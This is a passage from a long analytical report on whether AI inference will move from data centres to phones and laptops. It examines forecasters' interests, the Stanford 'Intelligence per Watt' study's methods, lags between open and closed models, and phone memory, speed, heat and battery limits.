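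Events since Bosch wrote have supported him. He quoted scenarios from the market researcher IDC in which smartphone sales would shrink by between 2.9% and 5.2% in 2026. In October Amon put the fall at 20%, with memory prices up five to six times and cheaper phones hit hardest. Amon blamed supply and said there was no problem with demand, though he sells phone chips and so has an interest in saying so. But Bosch's argument explains the present better than it rules out a later shift to devices, because memory makers can build more factories. If work did begin to leave the data centres, orders for HBM would fall, wafers would become available for phones, and the obstacle Bosch describes would start to shrink.

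His other argument would hold even if memory were cheap. A company that runs its model in its own data centre sees each failure as it happens. Once the model is on ten million devices, the company sees failures only if it has designed a way to collect the evidence. Like Ng's point about subscriptions, this gives software companies a reason to stay in the cloud even if the phone could do the job. Bosch advises startups against moving to devices just to save on computing. He would reserve devices for work the cloud can't do, such as tasks without a connection, tasks with data that must not leave the device, and control of machines that move, such as a robot arm that has to decide for itself when to stop. Huang made a similar point in 2025 when he called physical AI the real frontier at the edge, according to a venture investor's account in Mayfield's *Edge and Sovereign AI with Jensen Huang*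 (2025).

### What the forecasters sell

Qualcomm would profit from AI work being split between devices and data centres, because it plans to sell chips for both. GSMA Intelligence's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026* (2026) puts phones at about 72% of its revenue at the end of 2025. By its 2029 financial year, the company wants a third of its revenue to come from phones, a third from cars and other connected devices, and a third from data centres. In its June 2026 announcement to investors (Qualcomm, 2026), it also anticipates that agents will give people a reason to replace their devices. Qualcomm makes modems, so it would benefit from the traffic between device and cloud too. Constellation Research's *Qualcomm outlines cloud to edge vision for AI* describes the company's plan to link the two through 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

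Qualcomm began to ship AI chips for data centres in October 2026. *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Faces Its First Real Data Center Test On February 2* (Prior, 2026) gives its sales targets as $5 billion for the 2027 financial year, most of it from two cloud companies, and $15 billion for 2029. The larger sum is about 3.5% of Nvidia's current annual data-centre revenue. Amon told the UBS audience that Qualcomm needs only a small portion of this market. He also thought that small appliances would soon run models of several hundred billion parameters, and that data centres would then have to compete on tokens per dollar and per watt, where a maker of phone chips has experience. The plan is weak evidence that Qualcomm expects AI work to stay in data centres, because its phone business is shrinking as Apple stops buying from it, and it would have to look for other customers whatever Amon believed.

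Huang, by contrast, was speaking against his interest when he praised phones. Hasani has an interest in AI moving to devices. Ng wrote that AI Fund was exploring edge applications, and that Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the PC makers all wanted people to replace their computers at a time when PC sales had slumped. Bosch is a consultant and invests in startups. SemiAnalysis and Stratechery sell subscriptions, and MBI Deep Dives publishes a list of the shares its author owns.

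Some of those who take a shift to devices seriously have a financial interest in the question. Srinivas has server bills to pay, and Together, which contributed to the Stanford study, does business in open models. Baker and Tunguz are professional investors, so their public statements may reflect what they already own. Klement and Maunder make the boldest claims and have the least obvious stake in them. Such interests are a reason to check a forecaster's numbers, but they are weak evidence of who is right.

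### Six questions of fact

The three forecasts (a shift to devices, a division of labour and concentration) disagree mainly on these points:

1. **How much everyday AI use can small models handle?** A shift to devices requires small models to satisfy most people even as the best models improve. Concentration could survive this, if everyday requests use little of the computing.
2. **How large a model can a phone or laptop run with the memory, battery and cooling it has?** Amon's unnamed companies want 100 billion parameters by 2028. Bosch expects the price of memory to keep capable models on expensive devices.
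3. **Does a chip that serves one owner cost less than a share of a data-centre chip?** Baker calls AI on the phone free, while Patel and Wisdom's argument about batching favours the server.
4. **Will models learn from their owners on the device?** If they do, some training leaves the data centre as well, and people have a reason to prefer a weaker model that knows them.
5. **How much of a robot's computing has to happen on board?** Nobody wants a robot to ask a server whether to stop. Slower work, such as planning a task, could happen in either place.
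6. **Will demand for tokens grow faster than devices can take it over?** If Thompson is right about agents, data centres could lose most of today's requests and still need more chips.

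## How much everyday AI use small models can handle

Klement and Tunguz both base their forecasts on *Intelligence per Watt*, a Stanford-led study which found that local models can answer 88.7% of everyday questions. That figure covers a narrower kind of use than investors tend to assume, and no single model reached it.

### A million questions

Saad-Falcon and colleagues assembled a little over a million questions from four collections. Half a million are prompts that people typed into ChatGPT, taken from WildChat. Another half million are reasoning problems from NaturalReasoning, mostly in science, mathematics and computing. The rest are multiple-choice questions, with 12,000 from MMLU Pro, a test of general academic knowledge, and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 subjects at graduate level. For each question, the model receives one message and gives one answer. It has no tools or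 files, and the user can't clarify the request. The researchers left out chats that weren't in English and prompts longer than 32,000 characters, roughly 6,000 words.

They put the questions to more than 20 local models from four families: Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0. For comparison, they tested three of the best closed models of October 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

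Each answer scored one or zero. The reasoning problems and exams had reference answers to mark against. Chat has no correct answer, so another language model acted as judge. It read the local model's reply beside one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, wrote its own answer, and chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the local reply being significantly better to the larger model's being significantly better. The judge weighed correctness, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity for open-ended requests, but only correctness for technical ones. A local model therefore "handles" a chat request if the judge prefers its reply or declares a tie.

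The yearly success rates that Tunguz quotes each come from a single model: Mixtral 8x7B in 2023 (23.2%), Llama 3.1 8B in 2024 (48.7%) and GPT-OSS-120B in 2025 (71.3%). GPT-OSS-120B is too large for any phone and most laptops. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a good phone, averaged 49.6%, and Qwen3-14B averaged 60.0%.

The table gives some of the success rates, in per cent. The last row gives the results when the researchers pick the best local model for each question.

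| Model | Chat | Reasoning | MMLU Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 81.9 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 87.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.2 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 51.8 |
| Best local model for each question | 97.8 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 77.0 |

The overall figures are plain averages of the four columns, so 12,000 exam questions count as much as half a million chats. The 88.7% is therefore an average of four test scores, which is not quite the same as a share of what people ask.

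### Picking the winner afterwards

A question counts towards the 88.7% if at least one of the 20 local models got it right. A laptop owner can't benefit from this, because they would have to run all 20 and already know which answer to believe.

The method also rewards luck. MMLU Pro questions have ten possible answers, so if twenty models guessed at random, each would score about 10%, but at least one would be right on about 88% of the questions. The models in the study do far better than chance, so luck explains only part of the result, but the method credits every lucky answer and never penalises a wrong one. The researchers acknowledge this when they explain that local models "beat" the closed ones on three of the four collections because there were more than 20 local models to choose from and only three closed ones.

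In the same paper's breakdown by subject, at least one local model could solve 63.0% of reasoning problems, against 88.3% in the main results, perhaps because the breakdown draws on fewer models. The share is 40.8% in architecture and engineering. Averaging the overall 63.0% with the share for chat gives 80.7%, the figure the researchers use when they simulate a working system. Local models have barely improved on the hardest reasoning problems, solving 3.3% of them in 2023 and 4.7% in 2025.

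By the study's estimate, a single model on a very good computer can handle 71.3% of everyday AI use, and the share is closer to half on a phone.

### A low bar for chat

The choice of Qwen3-235B as the yardstick for chat matters because it was not the best model available. On the reasoning problems it trailed the best closed model by 12.9 points, and on the two exams by 5.1 and 3.4. (In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' own web summary, the comparison is with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper, which describes the procedure in detail, has Qwen3-235B.)

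The chat scores show that the test can barely distinguish between the stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B, which runs on a high-end Mac, won or tied 89.2% of the time, compared with 81.9% for GPT-5, the best model OpenAI then sold. The judge probably saw little difference between the stronger models' answers to short requests and decided on length or style, not on which model was better at conversation.

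This lends some support to Saad-Falcon's claim that most people couldn't tell a good open model from a frontier one on everyday tasks, because if a careful judge can't tell two replies apart, a busy user probably can't either. But 47.1% of the chat prompts fall under arts, design and entertainment, and only 1.4% under office work. The prompts also date from 2024 or earlier, before most people had used a reasoning model or an agent.

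### Efficiency, and where the savings come from

The study is named after intelligence per watt, which is a model's average accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws while answering. For the best local model and chip of each year, this ratio rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Tunguz quotes a factor of 3.1 for better models, which is the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%. The factor of 1.7 he quotes for better chips is the fall in power, from about 290 watts for Mixtral on a workstation card to about 170 watts for GPT-OSS-120B on Apple's M4 Max.

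The ratio leaves out time, so a chip that takes twice as long at the same power scores just as well. The researchers therefore also calculated accuracy per joule (one joule is one watt for one second). On that measure, efficiency improved 18-fold in 16 months, mostly because chips got faster.

Chips in devices aren't inherently more efficient than server chips, though. Running the same models, Nvidia's B200 server chip got 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as much per joule. SambaNova's SN40L, another server chip, got 6.5 to 7.4 times as much per joule as the M4 Max. A phone chip did well per watt but took many times longer to answer. All these chips answered one question at a time, which favours the M4 Max, since a server in a data centre would batch its requests.

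The well-known saving comes from a simulation of a day's traffic of 80.2 million requests. A router sent each request either to one of four small models on M4 Max chips or to Qwen3-235B on an Nvidia H200 server chip. Compared with sending everything to the large model, a perfect router, which always predicts correctly whether a small model will succeed, cut energy by 80.4%, computing by 77.3% and cost by 73.8%. A router that was right 80% of the time, which is realistic, cut them by 64.3%, 61.8% and 59.0%.

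Saad-Falcon and colleagues say the savings come mainly from the smaller models, and that the hardware gives no advantage. A data centre can run Qwen3-8B as easily as a Mac can, and more efficiently. The cost figures show this more clearly because they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models that run on other companies' servers. Qwen3-8B cost about 14 cents there per million tokens written, and Qwen3-235B cost 88 cents. The 59% is therefore roughly what a customer would save by switching to smaller models that still run in a data centre.

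The simulation also assumes that routing mistakes never reduce quality, because the large model answers any request the router misjudges. In a real product, though, someone or something has to notice that the small model's answer is wrong, and a user may miss a wrong answer that sounds confident.

Even so, very small models can handle many chat requests. When the system could route only to models of up to 4 billion parameters, it cut the cost of chat requests by 65% while matching the large model's accuracy. With models of up to 20 billion parameters, it cut the cost by 90%. The savings on reasoning problems were 53% and 73%, respectively. If most of what people ask resembles WildChat, phones could answer much of it.

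### The agent test in the appendix

The study barely covers agents. According to its web summary, it left out tool use, long-horizon planning and long documents, where local models are known to trail frontier models by up to 45 percentage points.

An appendix to the paper reports a small test of open-weight models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve finding things out with the help of tools, and 80 from Terminal-Bench 2, which are done at a computer's command line. The models ran on a Mac with an M4 Max and on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The strongest, the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.5, finished 14.2% of the GAIA tasks on the Mac and 16.4% on the server. On Terminal-Bench 2 it finished 37.5% on the Mac and 39.7% on the server. GPT-OSS-120B, the best single model in the main study, finished 28.2% of the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks on the Mac and 30.4% on the server.

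The Mac took about eleven times as long and used two to three times as much energy. The researchers call the test a sanity check and conclude that their main patterns carry over to agents. Moving a model from a server to a Mac lowered its score by only about two points, even after it was quantized to fit. But the test compares each model only with itself and includes no closed frontier model, so we can't tell from it how much worse a local agent is than the one people pay for. The GAIA scores were also discouragingly low. Qwen3-235B, which served as the standard for good chat, finished 5.5% of the tasks on the server.

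### Months behind or years behind

Another way to judge small models is by how long ago the best closed models performed as well. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, performed as well as the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate drew on scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024.

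Epoch AI warned that the real lag could be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. One model in its data shows how large this effect can be, or at least how uneven small models are. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, also from the summer of 2025, got 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored ten months before. On MMLU Pro it got 52%, far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 77% and about the same as Claude 2.1, a model from nearly two years earlier, in November 2023.

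In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, but that figure covers open-weight models of any size, including those that need a server. Epoch's scores also allow a rough check on models that fit on a gaming card. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and would fit on such a card at 4 bits. It scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147 in April 2025, so the small model is at least ten months behind, towards the upper end of the 2025 estimate.

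The lag is longer on tests that model developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, puts it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. They suspect it is longer still on real work, because closed laboratories have more customers to learn from and care less about benchmark scores. Two flaws in their evidence would exaggerate the gap. Open models sometimes run badly on the outside servers that testers use, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists two more recent measurements, 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity (October 2026) and about 7 months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly (September 2026). These too are for open models of any size.

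In July 2026 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said the gap for personal hardware was years long. His estimate differs from Epoch AI's mostly because the two cover different hardware and different work.

GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models of mid-2026, has 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up about 370 GB, nearly three times the memory of the largest MacBook Pro. People who say open models are a few months behind closed ones are usually talking about models like this. Ahmad Osman, whose company Osmantic helps people run their own models, predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a single consumer graphics card, the RTX 5090, would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, or by late 2027. He called this estimate conservative.

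He relies on the "densing law", the finding that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score has been halving every three and a half months. The arithmetic is consistent. An RTX 5090 can hold perhaps 50 billion parameters at 4 bits with room for the conversation, so a model would need to match GLM-5.2's abilities with a fifteenth as many parameters. That takes about four halvings, or 14 months. But the law comes from 51 base models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, and nobody has shown that it holds for long agent tasks.

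Even if Osman is right and a gaming card reaches GLM-5.2's level in late 2027, it would still be about two years behind the frontier in agent work. GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on a set of agent benchmarks that SemiAnalysis put together. Osman's forecast is an enthusiast's, and it leads to the same answer as Brundage's.

Phones lag further behind the frontier than gaming cards do on the same kind of task. Tunguz (2026) calculates in *Pocket Power* that frontier ability takes three to four months to reach a laptop and 23 months to reach a phone. His example for phones is Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which he says matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024. Osman also says that an iPhone can now run a model as good as GPT-4o, though he doesn't name the model or a test.

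| Hardware | Kind of work | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including servers | Mixed benchmarks | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Any, including servers | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| One gaming card | Exams and chat ratings | 6–12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |
| One gaming card | Agent work | About 2 years, in late 2027 | Calculated from Osman's forecast |
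| Phone | Matching GPT-4o | 23 months | Tunguz |

Only Tunguz's estimate of three to four months for laptops is hard to reconcile with the others. It probably reflects the best benchmark result from the best model on the best laptop. For the phone and mid-range laptop that most people have, "years" is closer.

### Coding and agents on a laptop

Coding is the best place to look for signs that the lag is shrinking, because it is the agent work that people do most on their own computers. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, tracks the best open model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the intelligence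 of a score of 10. The improvement is still large. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes only 15 GB at 4 bits per weight.

These scores come from full-precision copies on servers. The article estimates that the local copy would score 1 to 3 points lower at 4 bits, and says answers slow by 30 to 50% once the conversation passes about 10,000 tokens. An agent that reads a few source files will reach that length in minutes.

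In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) writes that local models had always disappointed him, and that Qwen was the first that made sense to him as a general intelligence, though it made his MacBook uncomfortably hot on his lap. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software projects, Qwen scored 77.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, according to Neoteric (2026), an unsigned blog. Neoteric treats the ten-point gap as a turning point for local AI. But Qwen failed 23% of the tasks and Claude 12%, so Qwen's user would have nearly twice as many failures to find and repair.

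The newest laptop models show that benchmark results can be a poor guide to performance on real work. On 20 November 2026 Thinking Machines, an American AI laboratory, released Inkling 2 Mini, a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion of them active. According to KIberblick's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model passes each token through its middle layers three times, so that it can do more computation on a problem without writing out more reasoning. It takes about 20 GB of memory, and Ollama, a popular program for running local models, recommends a machine with at least 32 GB. Thinking Machines promised that it would beat every open model under 100 billion parameters at agentic coding.

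Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) also reports that Inkling 2 Mini beats Qwen3.8-27B, the latest version of Alibaba's model, on most published coding benchmarks. It is also fast, at about 200 tokens a second on two old gaming cards. But in the first independent test of real coding work, it ranked below Qwen because it read the code but edited no files. The article recommends Inkling for research and Qwen for heavy editing. Epoch AI warned about this problem a year earlier, but one test of a week-old model is weak evidence, and Thinking Machines may well fix the fault.

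For phones, most of the evidence on agents still comes from the companies selling the models. In November 2026, PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* announced a version of Qwen3.8 27B compressed to 5.9 GB, less than two bits per parameter, and called it by far the strongest model for agent work among those that take up a similar amount of memory. The model would fit on a well-equipped phone, but the phone would have to read all 5.9 GB for every token. At the iPhone 18 Pro's estimated bandwidth, that limits it to about 20 tokens a second, below the speed Baker thought people would want. An independent test of a model like this on a phone would give better evidence of whether phones will soon run capable agents.

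### Why "good enough" keeps moving

The Stanford study measured the rise from 23% to 71% on a fixed set of questions, so the percentage had to go up as small models improved each year. People's requests change as the models do, so the share of everyday requests that small models can handle may not have risen as much.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In 2023 the tests were multiple-choice questions, word problems and single-function programming tasks. After o1 appeared in September 2024, they were competition mathematics and obscure academic questions. In the current agent era, which Cloutier and colleagues date from Claude Opus 4.5, the tests are long tasks at a command line, on the web and in customer service. In each era, a closed laboratory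 took the lead with a new ability and open models then caught up. They are also catching up faster, having taken 8.5 months to match o1-preview and about five to match Claude Opus 4.5.

Their trend is good news only for the largest open models. It also explains why local AI still feels behind even though it is improving quickly. By the time a phone can do what GPT-4o did, its owner is used to an assistant that books trips. Baker's impatience with Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the same rise in expectations, over a few months.

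However, some tasks, such as checking grammar or translating a menu, need no more intelligence in 2026 than they did in 2023. Once a phone does them well, a better model has nothing left to improve. A better model isn't always preferable for skilled work either. In a comment on *How far behind are open models?*, one person with access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B says he sometimes chooses Qwen, the smaller model. It needs close supervision, so he keeps understanding his own code. He thinks open models will last on their own merits wherever people want to stay involved.

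Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation, and that closed laboratories could widen their lead by training directly on their users' feedback. If so, small models would take over a growing list of routine tasks, but matching the best models on everything else would become harder.

### What people use AI for

OpenAI's analysis of how people use ChatGPT, which the Stanford researchers cite, found that 77% of requests were for practical guidance, information or writing. Most of these are the kind of request on which small models do well in the study, and they favour the view that devices could answer most questions. (A share of requests is not a share of computing.)

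Spending suggests otherwise. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Customers spent that money on a product that appeals to them because it can do long, difficult jobs. The analysts still use Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher in their tests. They attribute this partly to better software around Fable 5 and partly to benchmarks being a poor guide to real work.

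Where people have switched to open models in large numbers, most of the visible growth is in data centres. Fireworks, which rents out open models on its own servers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Many of its customers could have run a smaller model on their own machines for free. Some surely do, and tokens generated on laptops are hard to count. But these customers chose to rent models on Fireworks' servers even after deciding they didn't need a closed frontier model.

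## Memory, power and heat on phones and laptops

Running an open model at home instead of renting it requires a machine that can hold the model in memory and read it fast enough. On a phone or an unplugged laptop, battery life and heat matter too. Most questions about memory can be answered with arithmetic, but power and heat have to be measured, and researchers published several sets of measurements in 2026.

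### What fits in memory

The memory a model's parameters take up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits stored for each, divided by eight. This gives 35 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but the real figure is closer to 38 GB, which *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026) uses, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors for decompressing the parameters. A high-end laptop can hold such a model, but a phone can't. The phones that run Apple's largest on-device model have 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories, and the operating system and open apps need some of that.

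The KV cache, the model's running record of the conversation, also takes up memory. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small Alibaba model, has 28 layers and stores 512 numbers per token in each, or about 29 KB per token at 16 bits per number. A conversation of 2,048 tokens takes only 59 MB, but one at the model's limit of 32,768 tokens takes 940 MB, more than the 750 MB that the parameters need at 4 bits. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested this model on four devices but capped conversations at 2,048 tokens, so its results show phones under favourable conditions, with a small cache.

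### How fast a model can answer

The chip reads every active parameter again for each token, so its top speed is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Vinjam and Narukulla apply this to the 70-billion-parameter model. At 38 GB per token, Apple's M4 Max could produce 10 or 11 tokens a second with the 400 GB/s they assume for it. The fastest version of the chip, with 546 GB/s, could reach 14. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 3,350 GB/s, could reach about 90 for a single user.

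They conclude that consumer hardware is already good enough for 70–80% of companies' inference. Ten tokens a second is fast enough for most readers, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. At that speed, a user would wait more than eight minutes for 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

The formula also gives the largest model that could meet Baker's forecast of 30 to 60 tokens a second on a phone. With 80 GB/s of memory bandwidth, roughly what last year's best phones had, a phone can read 2.7 GB per token at 30 tokens a second and 1.3 GB at 60. At 4 bits per parameter, that is 5.3 billion and 2.7 billion active parameters. The iPhone 18 Pro's estimated 115 GB/s raises these limits to 7.7 billion and 3.8 billion. More memory capacity, which Baker expected a bulkier phone to have, would not raise them.

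A mixture-of-experts model gets around the memory bandwidth limit by using only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen 3.5 Flash uses 3 billion of its 35 billion, so at 4 bits per parameter it reads 1.5 GB per token. The iPhone 18 Pro's bandwidth would allow it about 77 tokens a second, compared with fewer than 7 for an ordinary dense model of the same size. But all 35 billion parameters still have to be available, and they take up 17.5 GB.

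The table gives the top speed for one user, in tokens per second, with every model at 4 bits.

| Machine | Bandwidth | Dense, 8 billion | Dense, 70 billion | Mixture of experts, 35 billion (3 billion active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 GB/s | 15 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| iPhone 18 Pro | About 115 GB/s | 29 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | 546 GB/s | 140 | 14 | 360 |
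| RTX 5090 gaming card | 1,792 GB/s | 450 | Does not fit | 1,200 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 840 | 88 | 2,200 |

The 100-billion-parameter phone model that Amon described could therefore be fast enough if only about 4 billion parameters were active. The obstacle would be memory capacity.

Long conversations lower all these limits, because the chip also reads the KV cache for each token. When the cache is full, a chip running Qwen 2.5 1.5B reads more than twice as much per token as at the start, and the model's top speed on an iPhone 16 Pro falls from 80 tokens a second to about 36. Long conversations affect data centres too. Batching lets many users share each read of the parameters, but they can't share reads of the KV cache because each user has a separate one, according to slides from Stanford (2026).

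Phones don't reach these limits in practice. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, the iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40 tokens a second, half the theoretical 80. Patel and Wisdom's 2023 rule of thumb predicts about the same result because they assumed that other apps and the cache would take half the bandwidth. If the iPhone 18 Pro also reaches half its theoretical speed, it could run only 2 to 4 billion active parameters at Baker's speeds.

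### What happens when a phone keeps going

Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the same 258-token prompt, a request for a long essay on consciousness, 20 times on each device, with a one-second pause between runs. The essays were 564 to 1,789 tokens long, depending on the device.

| Device | Speed (tokens per second) | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40, falling to 24 | 5% of the battery for 20 answers |
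| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12, falling to 10 | 0.15 joules per token, with the screen off |
| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | 132, steady | 0.30 joules per token, graphics chip only |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H AI chip | 6.9, steady | 0.27 joules per token |

The iPhone began to slow by the third answer. A phone has no fan and sheds heat through its glass and metal case, so the software that manages the chip lowers its clock speed once the case gets warm. The Samsung slowed less, but only after the researchers had tuned its settings to keep it cool. With those settings, it took about 90 seconds to read a 258-token prompt. The researchers attribute that delay to the software setup, and they tested only one phone of each model, so the gap between the iPhone and the Samsung is weak evidence of how the two chips compare.

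Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the phone maker Huawei, measured in *EnerInfer* how hot a phone gets while running a language model. They take 42 °C as the highest comfortable temperature for the back of a phone. With the chip at full speed, the case could pass that within 100 seconds and reach 45 °C within 200. In a stress test that started from a warm 37 °C, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 690 tokens, enough for several email summaries, in the 40 seconds before the phone reached the limit. If a reasoning model needed 5,000 tokens for one hard question, the phone would pass the limit long before the model finished.

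The phone doesn't need to run at full speed, though. Zou and colleagues cite estimates that people read fewer than 5.3 words a second and speak fewer than three, so extra speed doesn't help people who read or hear a reply as it arrives. Chips use disproportionately more power at high clock speeds because a faster clock also needs a higher voltage. On a high-end phone, the researchers slowed a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 33 tokens a second to 12 and got 65% more tokens per joule from the AI chip and memory. In the stress test, lower clock speeds let the phone generate 1,784 tokens before it reached 42 °C, and a controller that predicted the temperature added another 28%.

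Slowing a chip too much can increase its energy use. On a laptop, the slowest settings that still produced five tokens a second used more energy per token than full speed did, because the chip draws some power for as long as it is on, and slow work keeps it on longer. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) makes the same point about overheated phones, where a forced slowdown can raise the total energy a long session uses. The paper suggests switching to a smaller model when the phone gets hot, but the answers would then get worse as the session went on.

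### What it costs in battery

An iPhone 16 Pro's battery stores about 14 watt-hours, or 50,000 joules. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, generating 20 answers used 5% of the battery in 11 minutes, or about 4 watts and 0.15 joules per token. These figures are rough because the iPhone's battery reading is coarse. At that rate, a full battery would last for about 400 answers, or three and a half hours of continuous work.

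Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested larger models on an iPhone 16 Pro. Qwen3-4B at 4 bits took 36.8 seconds per question and drew 9.5 watts, so each answer used 350 joules. A full battery would last for about 140 answers, or an hour and a half of continuous work. That is roughly a third as many answers as in the other iPhone test, from a model nearly three times as large. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that a model's energy use rises almost in proportion to its number of parameters. The two iPhone tests fit that pattern, though the answers probably differed in length.

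Answering thirty questions a day with the 4-billion-parameter model would use only about a fifth of the battery, but the device would need charging if an agent worked in the background all afternoon.

Sending a request to a data centre also uses battery, because the screen stays on and the modem has to transmit. When Zou and colleagues had a phone polish a piece of text, doing the work on the device drew 38% more power than sending it to a data centre. Their savings on the AI chip and memory cut total energy use by only 4 to 11%, because much of a phone's energy goes on other things in either case.

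The same model on a Mac with an M4 Max answered in 3.5 seconds, about ten times as fast as the iPhone. The Mac's memory bandwidth is nine times as high, which explains nearly all of the difference in speed. The iPhone used less energy per answer, 350 joules against 840 for the Mac. That comparison is unreliable because it puts the Mac's power draw at 240 watts, while the same study gives the chip's maximum as 145 watts. Even at 145 watts, the Mac would have used about 500 joules. The iPhone got 38.0% of the questions right, compared with 44.5% for the same model on the Mac. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the gap to cruder compression and the iPhone's 8 GB of memory.

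### Getting more from the same memory

The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* summarises a review of the field by Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi, who think the biggest advances on phones have come from better ways to build, train and compress models, more than from faster chips. Compression is the clearest example, because halving the bits per parameter halves the memory a model needs and doubles its top speed.

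Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5, and accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points at each step, from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4. On graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B at 4 bits scored slightly higher than Qwen3-4B at 16 bits (49.0% against 48.5%) and took up slightly less memory (7 GB against 8 GB). On the iPhone, going from 16 bits to 4 made Qwen3-4B 2.5 times as fast, well short of the fourfold gain that the formula allows. A 4-bit model can shrink by at most another three quarters, because each weight needs at least 1 bit.

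Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small "draft" model guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. If the guesses are right, one reading of the large model's parameters yields several tokens. The method suits phones because checking several tokens at once resembles reading a prompt, which phones do 15 to 25 times as fast as writing an answer, according to Zou and colleagues. Vinjam and Narukulla say it usually makes generation two to three times as fast. With careful checking, the answer is as good as the large model's own. However, the draft model takes up memory that a phone can hardly spare, and wrong guesses waste energy.

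Better use of the chips already in phones could help as much. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, compared five software packages for running models on phones and found that the choice of package could change the speed on the neural processor by up to ten times. Neural processors were the fastest part of the phone for reading the prompt, but central processors were fastest for writing the answer, because neural processors work best on large blocks of a fixed size and answers are written one token at a time. Cai and colleagues estimate that better settings could cut the energy use of models on the neural processor by up to 53%. That would be a large saving for a battery-powered device, but it could be made only once, and most of it comes from fixing waste.

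### Keeping the model in storage

A phone has far more flash storage than memory, so a model too large for memory could run from flash instead. In 2023 Patel and Wisdom dismissed this idea as far too slow. Most phones and PCs read storage at less than 1 GB a second, and a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would have to read 14 GB for every token.

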